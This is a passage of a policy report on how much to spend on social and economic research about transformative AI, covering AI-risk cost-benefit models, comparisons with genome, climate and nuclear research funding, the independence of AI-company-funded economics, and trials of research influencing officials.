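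Now suppose that AI improves so quickly in 2028 that most office jobs in the area disappear. The comparison is still fair, because both groups face the same shock and only one receives the money, but the measured effect of the payments now depends on how many jobs remain. In the first year, perhaps 50% of the comparison group and 40% of the recipients have jobs, which suggests that the payments led some people to work less or search for longer. By the third year, the figures might be 15% and 14%, because there are few jobs left for recipients to turn down. A three-year average would not describe the economy in either the first or the third year, so the researchers should report each year separately.

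Other findings would become more valuable after the shock. Anthropic wants long trials of unconditional income to follow family stability, children's development, civic participation and how people structure their time. Many economic models treat all time outside work as leisure, and economists have to assume how much people value it. A trial could show whether a bookkeeper in her third year without a job is looking after her parents, studying or becoming depressed. In the Stanford volume, Stevenson looks for clues in how women found purpose after machines took over much of the housework. But many of those women could take paid jobs, an option that people displaced by AI might not have.

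The trial would also produce practical knowledge, such as how to find people who qualify, how quickly an agency can pay them and how many never apply. A government would need this knowledge in 2030 whatever AI could do by then.

Researchers need theory to study the effects that a trial of this size can't produce. Payments to 10 million people might change rents and prices in a way that payments to 375 people don't. The recipients also know that the payments will stop, so they may save more and keep looking for work longer than people with a permanent income would. The trial also can't show how to fund a national scheme once wages are too small a share of national income to provide much tax.

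Becker's questions affect how soon the results are needed. A government that expects AI to improve as fast as in the model's quickest case can't wait until 2030, and would have to base its first scheme on one year of data. Even so, his criticism applies less to the trial than to most studies of current tools, because people will need money to live on however capable AI becomes. An experiment on how much faster clerks write letters with a 2027 chatbot, for example, could be out of date before publication.

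## How much spending would be enough

People who propose a spending target for this research usually either estimate what the public would pay to avoid the risks of AI or copy the share of funding that goes to similar research in another field, such as genetics. Either method can produce a figure far above current spending or well below it, depending on assumptions that nobody can check yet.

### What people would pay to avoid a risk

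American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people give up for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, because nobody knows in advance whose life will be saved.

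In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Chad Jones (2025) applies this value to the chance that AI kills everyone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States' annual GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger arrives within 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5–10% of income a year. Jones compares this with Covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

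The $100,000 would buy complete safety, which no programme can offer, so Jones also has to estimate how well the spending works. His rule of thumb multiplies three numbers:

effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP

The 180 is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000. The 0.01 means that spending 1% more would reduce the risk by 0.01% of its size. Jones considers this value plausible, but it is a guess. If the true value were 0.001, the answer would be only 0.18%.

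His full model replaces that guess with a curve on which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, x is the amount spent, and α measures how well the spending works. In the baseline, the danger comes once, after ten years. The initial risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. The figure falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as today's population. He also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

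These percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income, or $88,000 a person at an income of $56,000 a year. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 draft seems to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If all ten years of cost are included, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%.

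Many AI researchers put the existential risk from AI above 1%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected model gives spending of 8.3% of GDP a year. The model therefore supports very large spending for people who accept the survey estimates, but not for people who think the risk is 1%. In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones still describes spending at least 1% of GDP a year as justified in most of the cases he considered.

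The same correction reduces the rule of thumb from 1.8% of GDP a year to 0.18%, or about $50 billion a year for the United States, whereas the corrected model gives zero for the same 1% risk. The answers differ because the rule of thumb assumes that the first few billion dollars work extremely well, while the model assumes they work only slightly better than later spending, and no data show which assumption is right.

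For a small budget, it is easier to calculate how much the spending would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. Non-technical research received $100 million in 2025, on the best guess, which equals the value of ten lives. In a population of about 340 million Americans, that spending would be justified if it reduced the chance of extinction by three in 100 million. A useful research programme could easily do that, but nobody could measure such a small change.

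Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also get a very large figure. They compare a future with risky AI to one in which AI certainly goes well but people give up a fixed share of consumption every year for ever. They find that giving up at least 10% would be worth it, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic, believes. But this figure, too, is for eliminating the risk entirely.

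*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a post on an effective altruism forum, converts Jones's percentages into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States and compares this with just over $100 million spent on AI safety worldwide in 2024. A reader objected that some charities save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, 1/2,000 of the $10 million value placed on an American life. The poster replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who already use the $10 million figure. That is a fair answer for US government spending, but private donors can give wherever their money saves the most lives.

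### Why this does not set a research budget

A foundation could not use even a perfect estimate of this kind to decide how much to spend on economics or governance. Jones's model is about extinction, and it uses a single representative person for the whole population. It therefore makes no distinction between a country where a few people own everything and one where everybody is comfortable, if average income is the same. Lost wages and shrinking tax revenue count as harms only if they cause deaths.

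The model also treats all efforts to reduce risk as one activity. A government with $50 billion could hire safety engineers, inspect data centres or pay companies to delay a release, but the equations don't show how to divide the money among them. Jones ends by asking which policies are needed, and whether to tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Economists would have to answer those questions, but his model can't be used to work out how much funding they need.

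Someone could do a similar calculation for economic policy. If a better retraining scheme raised pay by $1,000 a year for each of the 7.2 million vulnerable American workers mentioned earlier, it would be worth $7.2 billion a year. A 2% chance of finding such a scheme would justify spending about $144 million, even if the raise lasted only one year. But the 2% is invented, and a 0.2% chance would justify only about $14 million.

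### The genome project's 5%

Funders can avoid guessing the return on this research by copying the share of spending that another field set aside for similar work. The best-known example is the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003. In 1988 James Watson, who led the work at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), promised to spend part of the budget on studying the project's effects on society. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) recounts that the NIH began with 3% and reached 5% in 1991. Its partner, the Department of Energy, gave 3% after Senator Al Gore criticised it for reserving nothing. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum for the NIH's genome centre.

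Nobody seems to have based the 5% on a calculation of what the questions were worth. Some participants and observers saw the money as a political tax that Watson paid to get on with the science. He later said, "It kept us from being attacked", as quoted in *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly led the programme's working group, called the 95–5 division absurd and asked, "What about 50:50?"

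The programme has lasted much longer than the project. The two agencies had spent about $76 million on it by the end of fiscal 1999, and the NIH still spent $23.53 million on it in 2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

Evaluators liked the research more than the way the agencies organised it. In 1996 a joint NIH/DOE committee wanted the grants to continue, but found the working group's job far too broad. The group was supposed to guide research and also help make policy on matters such as health insurance, over which the funders of genome laboratories had little power. The committee recommended moving the policy work to the office of the health secretary. A second review, in 2000, praised widely cited publications and a draft law on genetic privacy, but found very few legal, philosophical or economic studies.

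Dolan and colleagues credit the research with contributing to a 2008 law against genetic discrimination and to the evidence behind a Supreme Court decision against patents on human genes. The law came 18 years after the programme began. They think it would be a mistake to require every such programme to show a direct effect on policy, but they want funders to decide who is responsible for turning research into proposals.

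Other countries adopted similar shares, with 4–5% for Dutch genomics and 2–5% for some Norwegian technology programmes. More recently, *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* proposed 5% for research on deliberately cooling the planet. Since these figures probably follow the American example, they are weak evidence that 5% is the right amount.

### Climate research

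The 5% was a deliberate choice, whereas the social science share of climate research funding came from thousands of separate decisions. Overland and Sovacool's *The misallocation of climate research funding* estimates that share from a database of 4.3 million grants from 333 funders, worth $1.3 trillion. It averages the results of a narrow search with nine climate terms and a broad one with 89. Between 1990 and 2018, the natural and technical sciences received about $40 billion for climate research, while the social sciences and humanities received $4.6 billion, about 10% of the total.

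Some of that 10% paid for work on subjects such as ancient civilisations and disaster recovery. To find research on how societies could reduce emissions, Overland and Sovacool classified 1,500 social science grants by title and summary. They estimate that this research received $393 million, which they describe as 5.21% of all climate research funding. But $393 million is less than 1% of $44.6 billion, so they presumably calculated the percentage from a different total.

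The database covers only competitive grants, so it misses much of the basic funding that universities receive in countries such as China, France and Germany. The broad search also picks up projects that only mention a term like "biofuel". Overland and Sovacool acknowledge that, as social scientists, they have an interest in more money for social science. They tested whether the gap exists because social science is cheaper, and found that its climate grants were slightly larger on average. They also admit that some of the work is poor, citing a review in which 29% of 4,444 energy studies had no research design.

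Overland and Sovacool report how funders divided money for climate research, and say their data can't determine exactly how it should be divided. An AI funder who copied the climate share would repeat what they consider a serious mistake.

### Nuclear policy after MacArthur

A field also needs money that lasts. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year to work on nuclear issues, including about $15 million from the MacArthur Foundation. In 2021 MacArthur told grantees that it was leaving the field. According to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, an assessment had found no "clear line of sight" to the programme's goals in the time allowed. Grantees replied that arms control takes decades. One pointed out that the number of nuclear weapons in the world had fallen from over 70,000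 to under 15,000 since the Reagan administration.

MacArthur provided about $30 million over three years to ease its exit. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), nearly half of the ten core organisations it supported found some replacement money in that time, but most still doubted that they could carry on as before. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave. The evaluation relied mainly on interviews with 68 people, so it is better evidence of how worried they were than of how many experts the field lost.

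New donors have since replaced some of the money. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported on a group of funders led by the Carnegie Corporation. The group's first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. Promising proposals totaled more than $68 million, and the group awarded $5.4 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*.

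AI safety is more exposed to the loss of one funder than nuclear policy was. Coefficient Giving provided about 73% of the money in the 2025 tally, whereas MacArthur provided about a third of nuclear funding, by Toma's figures. MacArthur now supports work on AI. In August 2026, the menu on MacArthur Foundation's *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028* (2026) listed "AI Opportunity" as one of its Big Bets, the time-limited programmes that also included its nuclear work.

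### The same shares applied to AI

The table applies these fields' shares to four totals. Two come from the funding tally: $550 million for AI safety in 2025 and a forecast of $1.8 billion for 2026. AI companies don't publish a combined figure for development spending, so the other two are round assumptions: $50 billion a year for research staff and training runs, and $400 billion including data centres. The nuclear share compares Toma's $47 million with the $63.4 billion a year she gives for American government spending.

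| Share copied | AI safety, 2025 ($550M) | AI safety, 2026 forecast ($1.8B) | AI development ($50B) | With data centres ($400B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome project, social research: 5% | $28M | $90M | $2.5B | $20B |
| Climate, all social science: 10% | $55M | $180M | $5B | $40B |
| Climate, social science of cutting emissions: 0.9% | $5M | $16M | $450M | $3.6B |
| Nuclear, private funding: 0.07% | $0.4M | $1.3M | $35M | $280M |

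The $100 million for non-technical research was more than three times a target of 5% of AI safety funding in 2025, but only 1/200 of a target of 5% of development spending including data centres. The target is about 140 times higher with the climate share than with the nuclear share, and more than 700 times higher with the largest total than with the smallest.

AI safety funding is a poor base for a percentage target. It already includes much of the research in question, and if donors neglect the whole subject, a fixed share of their giving will also be too small. The $50 billion is closer to the genome example, because Congress applied its 5% to a research budget. But AI companies spend much of their money on chips, and a rise in chip prices doesn't make it harder to design a tax.

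Comparing dollar amounts avoids having to choose a base for percentages. Social research on genetics receives about $23 million a year from the NIH's genome institute, private donors gave nuclear work $47 million, and social science on climate averaged about $160 million a year between 1990 and 2018. At $100 million, research on transformative AI falls between the nuclear and climate figures. But Toma considers nuclear work badly underfunded, and Overland and Sovacool think the same of social science on climate, so matching those fields' funding wouldn't show that AI research has enough.

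A more practical method could build on the nuclear consortium's figures. If the consortium judged the proposals correctly, it could have spent more than twelve times its $5.4 million on good work in that round. After each call for proposals, an AI funder could publish the amount it awarded and the total cost of the proposals it judged good, and raise its budget until the best proposal it rejects is no longer worth the cost. Anthropic's research fund could start doing this with its first round.

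## Whether research funded by AI companies is independent

AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation have promised more money for economic research than anyone else, and they have a lot to gain or lose from the answers. A funder can influence what the public learns without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and the researchers or by controlling the data they need and when and how they publish. OpenAI keeps some control over all four through its research exchange, while Google's awards seem to leave scholars almost entirely free once they have the money.

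Suppose five teams estimate how much an AI tool reduces the hiring of junior staff. The true figure is 5%, and their estimates are 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. If all five publish, the average is 5%. If the tool's maker asks the two teams with the highest estimates to spend another year checking their work before publishing, the average of the papers published in the meantime is 3%, although every team did honest work. The company could get a similar result by funding only economists whose methods tend to give low estimates, or by withholding data on the occupations where hiring fell most. It could also fund research on a different question, such as how much time the tool saves people who still have jobs.

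### What the terms allow

OpenAI (2026) published the terms of its Economic Research Exchange in June. Each project gets $25,000 for the lead researcher and $7,500 a month for an assistant, a total of $70,000 over six months. Researchers who sign a non-disclosure agreement can also use data on how people use OpenAI's products, but not the conversations.

Under OpenAI's call for proposals, researchers keep control of their study's design and analysis, but must share interim findings with OpenAI's economists and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path", which covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". A privacy check is reasonable, since a careless table could identify a small firm. "Appropriate context" is much vaguer and could mean anything from adding a footnote to rewriting the summary. In the call, OpenAI sets no deadline for its review and doesn't say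 whether researchers can publish over its objections, though the contract each researcher signs may settle both points.

OpenAI also chooses the projects. According to its application form, it may have a follow-up conversation with applicants whose proposals match its current priorities. Some of its suggested questions are awkward for the company, such as which occupations are losing jobs and whether firms are becoming dependent on AI platforms. But every applicant has to explain how data on OpenAI's tools would help, which probably favours research on users over research on people who lost their jobs and no longer use AI at work.

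Microsoft exercises less control over publication. Its *AI Economy Institute Cohort 3 Open Call* offers fellowships of $75,000 plus travel. Academic and industry experts, whom the call doesn't name, review the proposals. While drafting their papers, fellows attend workshops every two weeks and a three-day meeting with Microsoft staff, so the company can comment on early results. Fellows then submit their papers to open-access journals. Microsoft states that the findings are the authors' own, and the call gives it no right to block a paper.

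Microsoft influences the research it funds mainly by choosing the questions. Its 2026 call was for research on "frontier firms", which use AI on a large scale. Microsoft invites work on productivity and jobs, and that work could find that AI made these firms less productive or that they cut jobs. But readers would learn much less about firms that tried AI and gave it up. In an earlier call, the *AI Economy Institute (AIEI) Program*, Microsoft based a fifth of each proposal's score on fit with the institute's mission and mentioned further grants and consulting as possibilities. A researcher who hopes for consulting work has a reason to please Microsoft even if the company has no veto.

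Still, Microsoft hasn't excluded likely critics. The fellows announced in Microsoft's *Introducing our newest AIEI Cohort!* include Ilan Strauss, who co-directs the AI Disclosures Project, and Serena Booth, a former Senate policy fellow who studies how to protect workers from AI's effects. Two others are studying whether customers get locked in to particular suppliers of AI models, a question with implications for Microsoft.

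Google's unrestricted $100,000 awards come with early access to new models. Google doesn't explain how it chose the eight recipients. The company has no obvious way to influence a particular paper, but a scholar who wants early access to the next model might hesitate to annoy it.

Three of the eight also have ties to another AI company. Avinash Collis is a part-time economist in residence at OpenAI, Daniel Björkegren belongs to OpenAI's exchange, and Brian Jabarian is a Microsoft fellow. Having several sponsors makes a researcher less dependent on any one of them. But companies are also choosing some of the same people, which could make it harder to find expert reviewers without company ties for their papers.

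Anthropic's fund is far larger than any of these programmes. Publishing findings at key milestones, as the company prefers, would make it harder to hide bad news. But Anthropic doesn't say in its research agenda who will choose the grants, whether its staff will see drafts, or who will keep the data. The separate request for proposals and the grant contracts may cover these points. For a $5 million programme on users' wellbeing, Anthropic promised that grantees would "work fully independently" and publish openly. It could easily have made the same promise in the economic agenda.

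The conflict of interest varies by topic. Anthropic has little to gain from a particular result in a trial of apprenticeships. But it also wants to fund comparisons of taxes on profits, capital gains, computing power and automation, and it would have to pay some of those taxes.

The OpenAI Foundation has an even more direct conflict, because it owns a large part of OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the foundation's stake at about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares at the end of 2025. Siddarth and Zaremba want to study windfall taxes and a shift of taxation from labour to capital. If such a tax reduced the stake's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than six times what it has set aside for its economic programme.

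The foundation and OpenAI also have some people in common. Beaty reported that Wojciech Zaremba was one of the few OpenAI co-founders still working for the company when the foundation chose him to lead its work on AI resilience, which includes the economy. The foundation has also advertised for an economist to choose what to fund. According to OpenAI Foundation's *Head of Econ Lab*, this person should give its leaders enough information to trust the choices "without reviewing every proposal", so the leaders may not approve each grant. The economist must also take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. This requirement should help researchers like Becker, who want to study AI far more capable than today's, and could make it harder for sceptics to get funding.

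The table shows what each funder has published about its terms.

| Programme | Who selects | Who sees early results | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research exchange | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also reviews publications | OpenAI |
| Microsoft fellowships | Microsoft, with unnamed expert reviewers | Other fellows and Microsoft staff | Mostly the researchers or their partners |
| Google awards | Process not stated | No review mentioned | Not stated |
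| Anthropic research fund | Not stated in the agenda | The public, at milestones; company access not stated | Not stated in the agenda |
| OpenAI Foundation economic programme | Head of the Econ Lab, for the lab's projects | Not stated | Not stated |

### What only the companies can offer

The best argument for working with AI companies is that they have the data. Google's ATLAS study, described in *AI & Economy Research Program*, used 15 million interactions with the company's AI products, with identifying details removed. They came from more than 150 countries and covered 800 occupations and 4,000 tasks. A survey of workers is unlikely to match that detail, and people don't always remember what they used a chatbot for.

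Economists can use some AI company data without signing a contract. Anthropic publishes data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, so critics can do their own analysis. Its institute has promised to release more detailed figures more often. But the company still decides how to classify each use and which breakdowns to release. If it counts a task as helping a worker when the worker would call it replacement, nobody outside the company can check the conversations.

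Companies can also make funding decisions quickly. OpenAI's exchange promised decisions 26 days after its deadline. Microsoft closed its call on 23 March and planned to start the research in April. Government research councils often take many months to decide, and by then a proposed study of an AI system can be out of date.

Other funders can't easily replace AI companies' money. Schmidt Sciences chose its 19 researchers from more than 300 applicants, and its awards are small compared with Anthropic's fund. Microsoft's *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* reports more than 800 responses to the institute's calls since 2025, and the latest cohort has 23 people. If economists refused company money, much of this research probably wouldn't happen, and the companies would still publish studies by their own staff. An outside economist with a right to publish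 is usually a better source than a company report, even if the company paid for her assistant.

### What happened in medicine

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where companies have long paid for trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

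Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of independent studies favoured a drug, about 64% of sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, and the confidence interval (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide to show whether sponsorship mattered.

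Random assignment of patients, follow-up and reporting of the planned outcomes were about as good in the sponsored studies as in the others. Blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, was better. A reader who checked only these standard points would have missed the bias.

University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) reports that sponsors may influence a study through its design and the framing of its question. For example, a company could compare its new drug with too low a dose of an old one, which would mislead doctors even if the trial were otherwise fair. The Cochrane reviewers also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98), so it helps to read a company-funded paper's results before its summary.

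Companies might fund trials mainly when they already have good reason to think a drug works, which could explain some of the gap without bias. The reviewers still concluded that industry bias exists, and they had far more evidence than anyone has about AI. No comparable review of company-funded research on the economics of AI seems to exist.

The comparison with medicine works best for studies of a company's own product, such as a trial of whether Gemini makes office workers faster. It works less well for a trial of income support, which isn't an AI company's product. The direction of any bias is also harder to guess, because a study that exaggerates job losses could be as useful to an AI company as one that plays them down. A drug company wants its drug to look effective and safe, but an AI company may want investors to believe that its systems will replace millions of workers and legislators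 to believe that few people will suffer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a great deal of office work, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the company of using fear to get regulations that suit it.

### The economists who left OpenAI

Tom Cunningham, an economist now at METR, left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a WIRED investigation, he told colleagues that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member also left. WIRED's sources said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on harms such as job losses.

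Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, adds that an outside economist who had worked with OpenAI similarly complained that it increasingly published work that made its own technology look good. The complaint also predated Cunningham's departure. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024 and wrote that the company's high profile made it hard for him to publish on everything he cared about.

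OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should still discuss hard subjects. But he argued that people expect OpenAI to "take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world, and that it should build solutions as well as publish research on problems.

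Kwon's position is reasonable for a company deciding how to spend its own effort, but a poor rule for deciding what to publish. Nobody yet knows how to support millions of people who can't find work, but a paper showing that this problem is coming would still be useful. However, much of the case against OpenAI rests on anonymous sources, who don't identify a specific paper that the company blocked. Their accounts are good evidence that some OpenAI economists felt constrained, but they don't show how much research the public missed.

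OpenAI has since published some unflattering results. Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) reported in August that the company had found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee. A graph on page 26 of OpenAI's report showed that total use by businesses had stopped growing between about October and December 2025. Publishing these results shows that OpenAI does not hide all bad news, but they concern how much AI helps businesses, whereas the departing economists were worried about research on harm to workers.

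The chain of command is another reason for concern. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cites a WIRED report that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a veteran of political damage control. If so, the economists worked under an executive whose job was partly to protect the company's reputation.

OpenAI's global affairs staff also announced the grants to 14 think-tank projects. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) invited the recipients to challenge the company's assumptions, and Chalfant noted that they came from across the political spectrum. Some of the topics are close to OpenAI's interests. The Abundance Institute will study how states can supply more power for data centres, and the Tax Foundation will assess ways to tax an AI economy, including their effects on innovation.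 Windfall Trust will use its grant to expand working groups of economists and policy experts in several countries. An average of $71,000 in cash is unlikely to change the views of a large think tank but could matter more to a small one that hopes for another grant.

### Possible safeguards

Several donors could pool their money and let separate staff award the grants. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation announced a similar arrangement in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). They committed $15 million in money and other resources to support mathematicians who evaluate research produced by AI. A pool makes it harder for one company to favor researchers sympathetic to it. It offers less protection against interests that all AI companies share, such as avoiding a tax on computing power, so a pool for economic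 research would need other donors to contribute enough to outvote the companies.

An independent panel would reduce a company's influence over which researchers it funds. When Equitable Growth (2024), a Washington nonprofit that funds economic research, invited proposals on AI, it published the names of its five advisers, including Daron Acemoglu and Jason Furman. Three of the five held positions at Equitable Growth, so the panel wasn't fully independent, but applicants could see those connections. Anthropic could appoint a panel cheaply because it plans to make few awards. The panel should have the final decision, and its members should serve fixed terms so that the company can't remove them after an unwelcome choice. The company would still influence the research if it wrote the questions.

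Preregistration means publicly recording a study's question, methods and main outcomes before the results are known. The American Economic Association runs a registry for randomised trials. If a registered trial of job guarantees is never published, or its main outcome changes from employment to satisfaction, other researchers can ask why. Preregistration would suit Anthropic's large trials, but it is less convincing for a study of usage data that the company's staff have already examined.

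Preregistration probably wouldn't have removed much of the bias in medicine, because the Cochrane reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in selective reporting of outcomes. A preregistered trial can still make an unfair comparison. It could, for example, compare a new AI tutor with no teaching at all, when the useful comparison would be with an ordinary course that costs the same.

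A guaranteed right to publish would address the problem raised by Cunningham's departure. The contract could give the company 30 days to identify private information, after which the researchers could publish whatever they found. OpenAI has accepted a similar principle elsewhere. In November 2026 it pledged $2 million to a research network on AI and children (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*, 2026). The research teams control their conclusions, and the company said that even negative or inconclusive findings would be published. Findings about harm to children could be at least as damaging to OpenAI as findings about jobs, so it is hard to see why it couldn't offer economists the same terms. This safeguard costs little and would probably do the most good soonest, though researchers who need the company's data again next year might still soften their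 conclusions.

Only a legal right of access would end researchers' dependence on AI companies for data. Lab Online's *Industry sponsorship leads to bias in reported findings of clinical trials* quotes Lundh linking the findings about drug trials to calls for better access to raw data. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study risks such as harm to minors or elections, but its list of risks doesn't include job losses. A law for economic research could require AI companies to give usage data to a national statistics agency. Approved economists would analyse the data in a secure facility, and agency staff would check that the results don't reveal private information. The US Census Bureau already gives researchers access to confidential business records in a similar way.

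AI conversations are more sensitive than most business records, since people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' secrets. A law giving researchers access to AI companies' data could restrict them to counts of tasks by occupation, region and month, which they could use to answer many economic questions without seeing anyone's conversations. Such a law would take years to pass. The British AI Economics Institute will get data sooner because firms have agreed to provide it, but a voluntary agreement gives researchers little protection if a firm dislikes their findings.

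## Whether research and advocacy change what policymakers do

Several research teams have tested whether outreach changes officials' decisions by contacting some officials, chosen at random, and leaving others alone. A short briefing or a few calls from voters sometimes changed decisions about small, cheap measures. Strong evidence often made little difference by itself, and lobbyists who offered expert information had no detectable effect in four trials. These experiments test whether officials adopt or support a proposal after hearing about it. Research can also influence policy more slowly, by changing which options people consider, who works in government and which proposals are ready when a crisis comes.

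### Briefing mayors in Brazil

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with a Brazilian association of municipalities whose conventions attract thousands of local politicians. Brazilian mayors control many local policies, so they can usually act on what they learn.

In their first experiment, Hjort and colleagues measured how much 764 officials from 579 municipalities wanted to see research. About half the officials were mayors. Each guessed how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered them the result of a real trial, disclosing only the trial's location and size. Each official had 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and bid the most tickets they would give up to see the result. A computer then drew a random number of tickets. Officials who had bid at least that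 many gave up the number drawn and saw the result. Because a bid couldn't change the number drawn, officials had no reason to bid more or less than the result was worth to them.

The average bid was worth about $36. It came out of the official's own possible prize, so it doesn't show what a municipality would spend on research. Officials who saw a result moved their forecasts about 30% of the way towards it on average, though about a quarter didn't move at all. They gave large trials more weight than small ones, but less than a standard statistical rule would. A Colombian trial with 1,420 participants got 1.8 times the weight of a Jamaican one with 130, when the rule would give it 10.9 times. Officials showed little sign of dismissing unwelcome results.

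In the second experiment, Hjort and colleagues tracked what governments did. At a convention in late 2016, they randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. The presenter described several trials of such letters, including one in Peru where a simple reminder raised tax compliance by 10%. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came.

Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. About 32% of the comparison group used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly zero to 21 points). This effect narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

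The 10-point effect applies only to mayors who attended. Averaged over everyone invited, the effect is about 4 points, or some 34 extra municipalities out of 881. That is still a very good result for a 45-minute talk. But Hjort and colleagues couldn't rule out that the mayors only needed to hear that reminder letters existed, or that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well. In support of their own explanation, beliefs about how well the letters work were about 20% more accurate in municipalities whose mayors attended. Tax officials who worked for those mayors also had more accurate beliefs.

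### What American cities did with their own trials

If a lack of information were the main obstacle, governments that run their own trials would usually adopt what works. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests small changes to government messages. In one trial, some people with unpaid traffic fines got the usual letter and others got a simpler one. The evidence from these trials had an unusually good chance of being adopted, because city staff helped design the messages, any legal or political objections had come up before the trial, and the team explained the results to the city afterwards.

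Cities later used a tested message after only 27% of the trials. The rate was 30% when the message had a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25% when it had no effect or made things worse. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance. When a city had tested several versions and kept one, it kept the most effective in five cases out of six. Cities seem to have used the evidence to choose between versions of a message, but not to decide whether to send one.

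Whether the city already sent that kind of message mattered much more. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of 21 trials (67%) that changed an existing message, but in only 6 of 52 (12%) that introduced a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked 118 people, mostly researchers, to predict this gap. Their average prediction was 11 percentage points, while the actual gap was 55.

The gap was about the same for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, as for paper letters, so printing and postage can't explain it. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to inertia. Someone already sends an existing letter and can easily change its wording, but somebody has to decide to keep sending a new letter after the trial, and usually nobody did. When asked what would help most, city employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

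Cities were not randomly assigned to have existing letters, so some other difference between the trials could explain part of the gap. However, the gap was just as large in comparisons within the same city and between trials on similar subjects. The gap also meant that cities got about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting every message that worked.

### Experiments on lobbying

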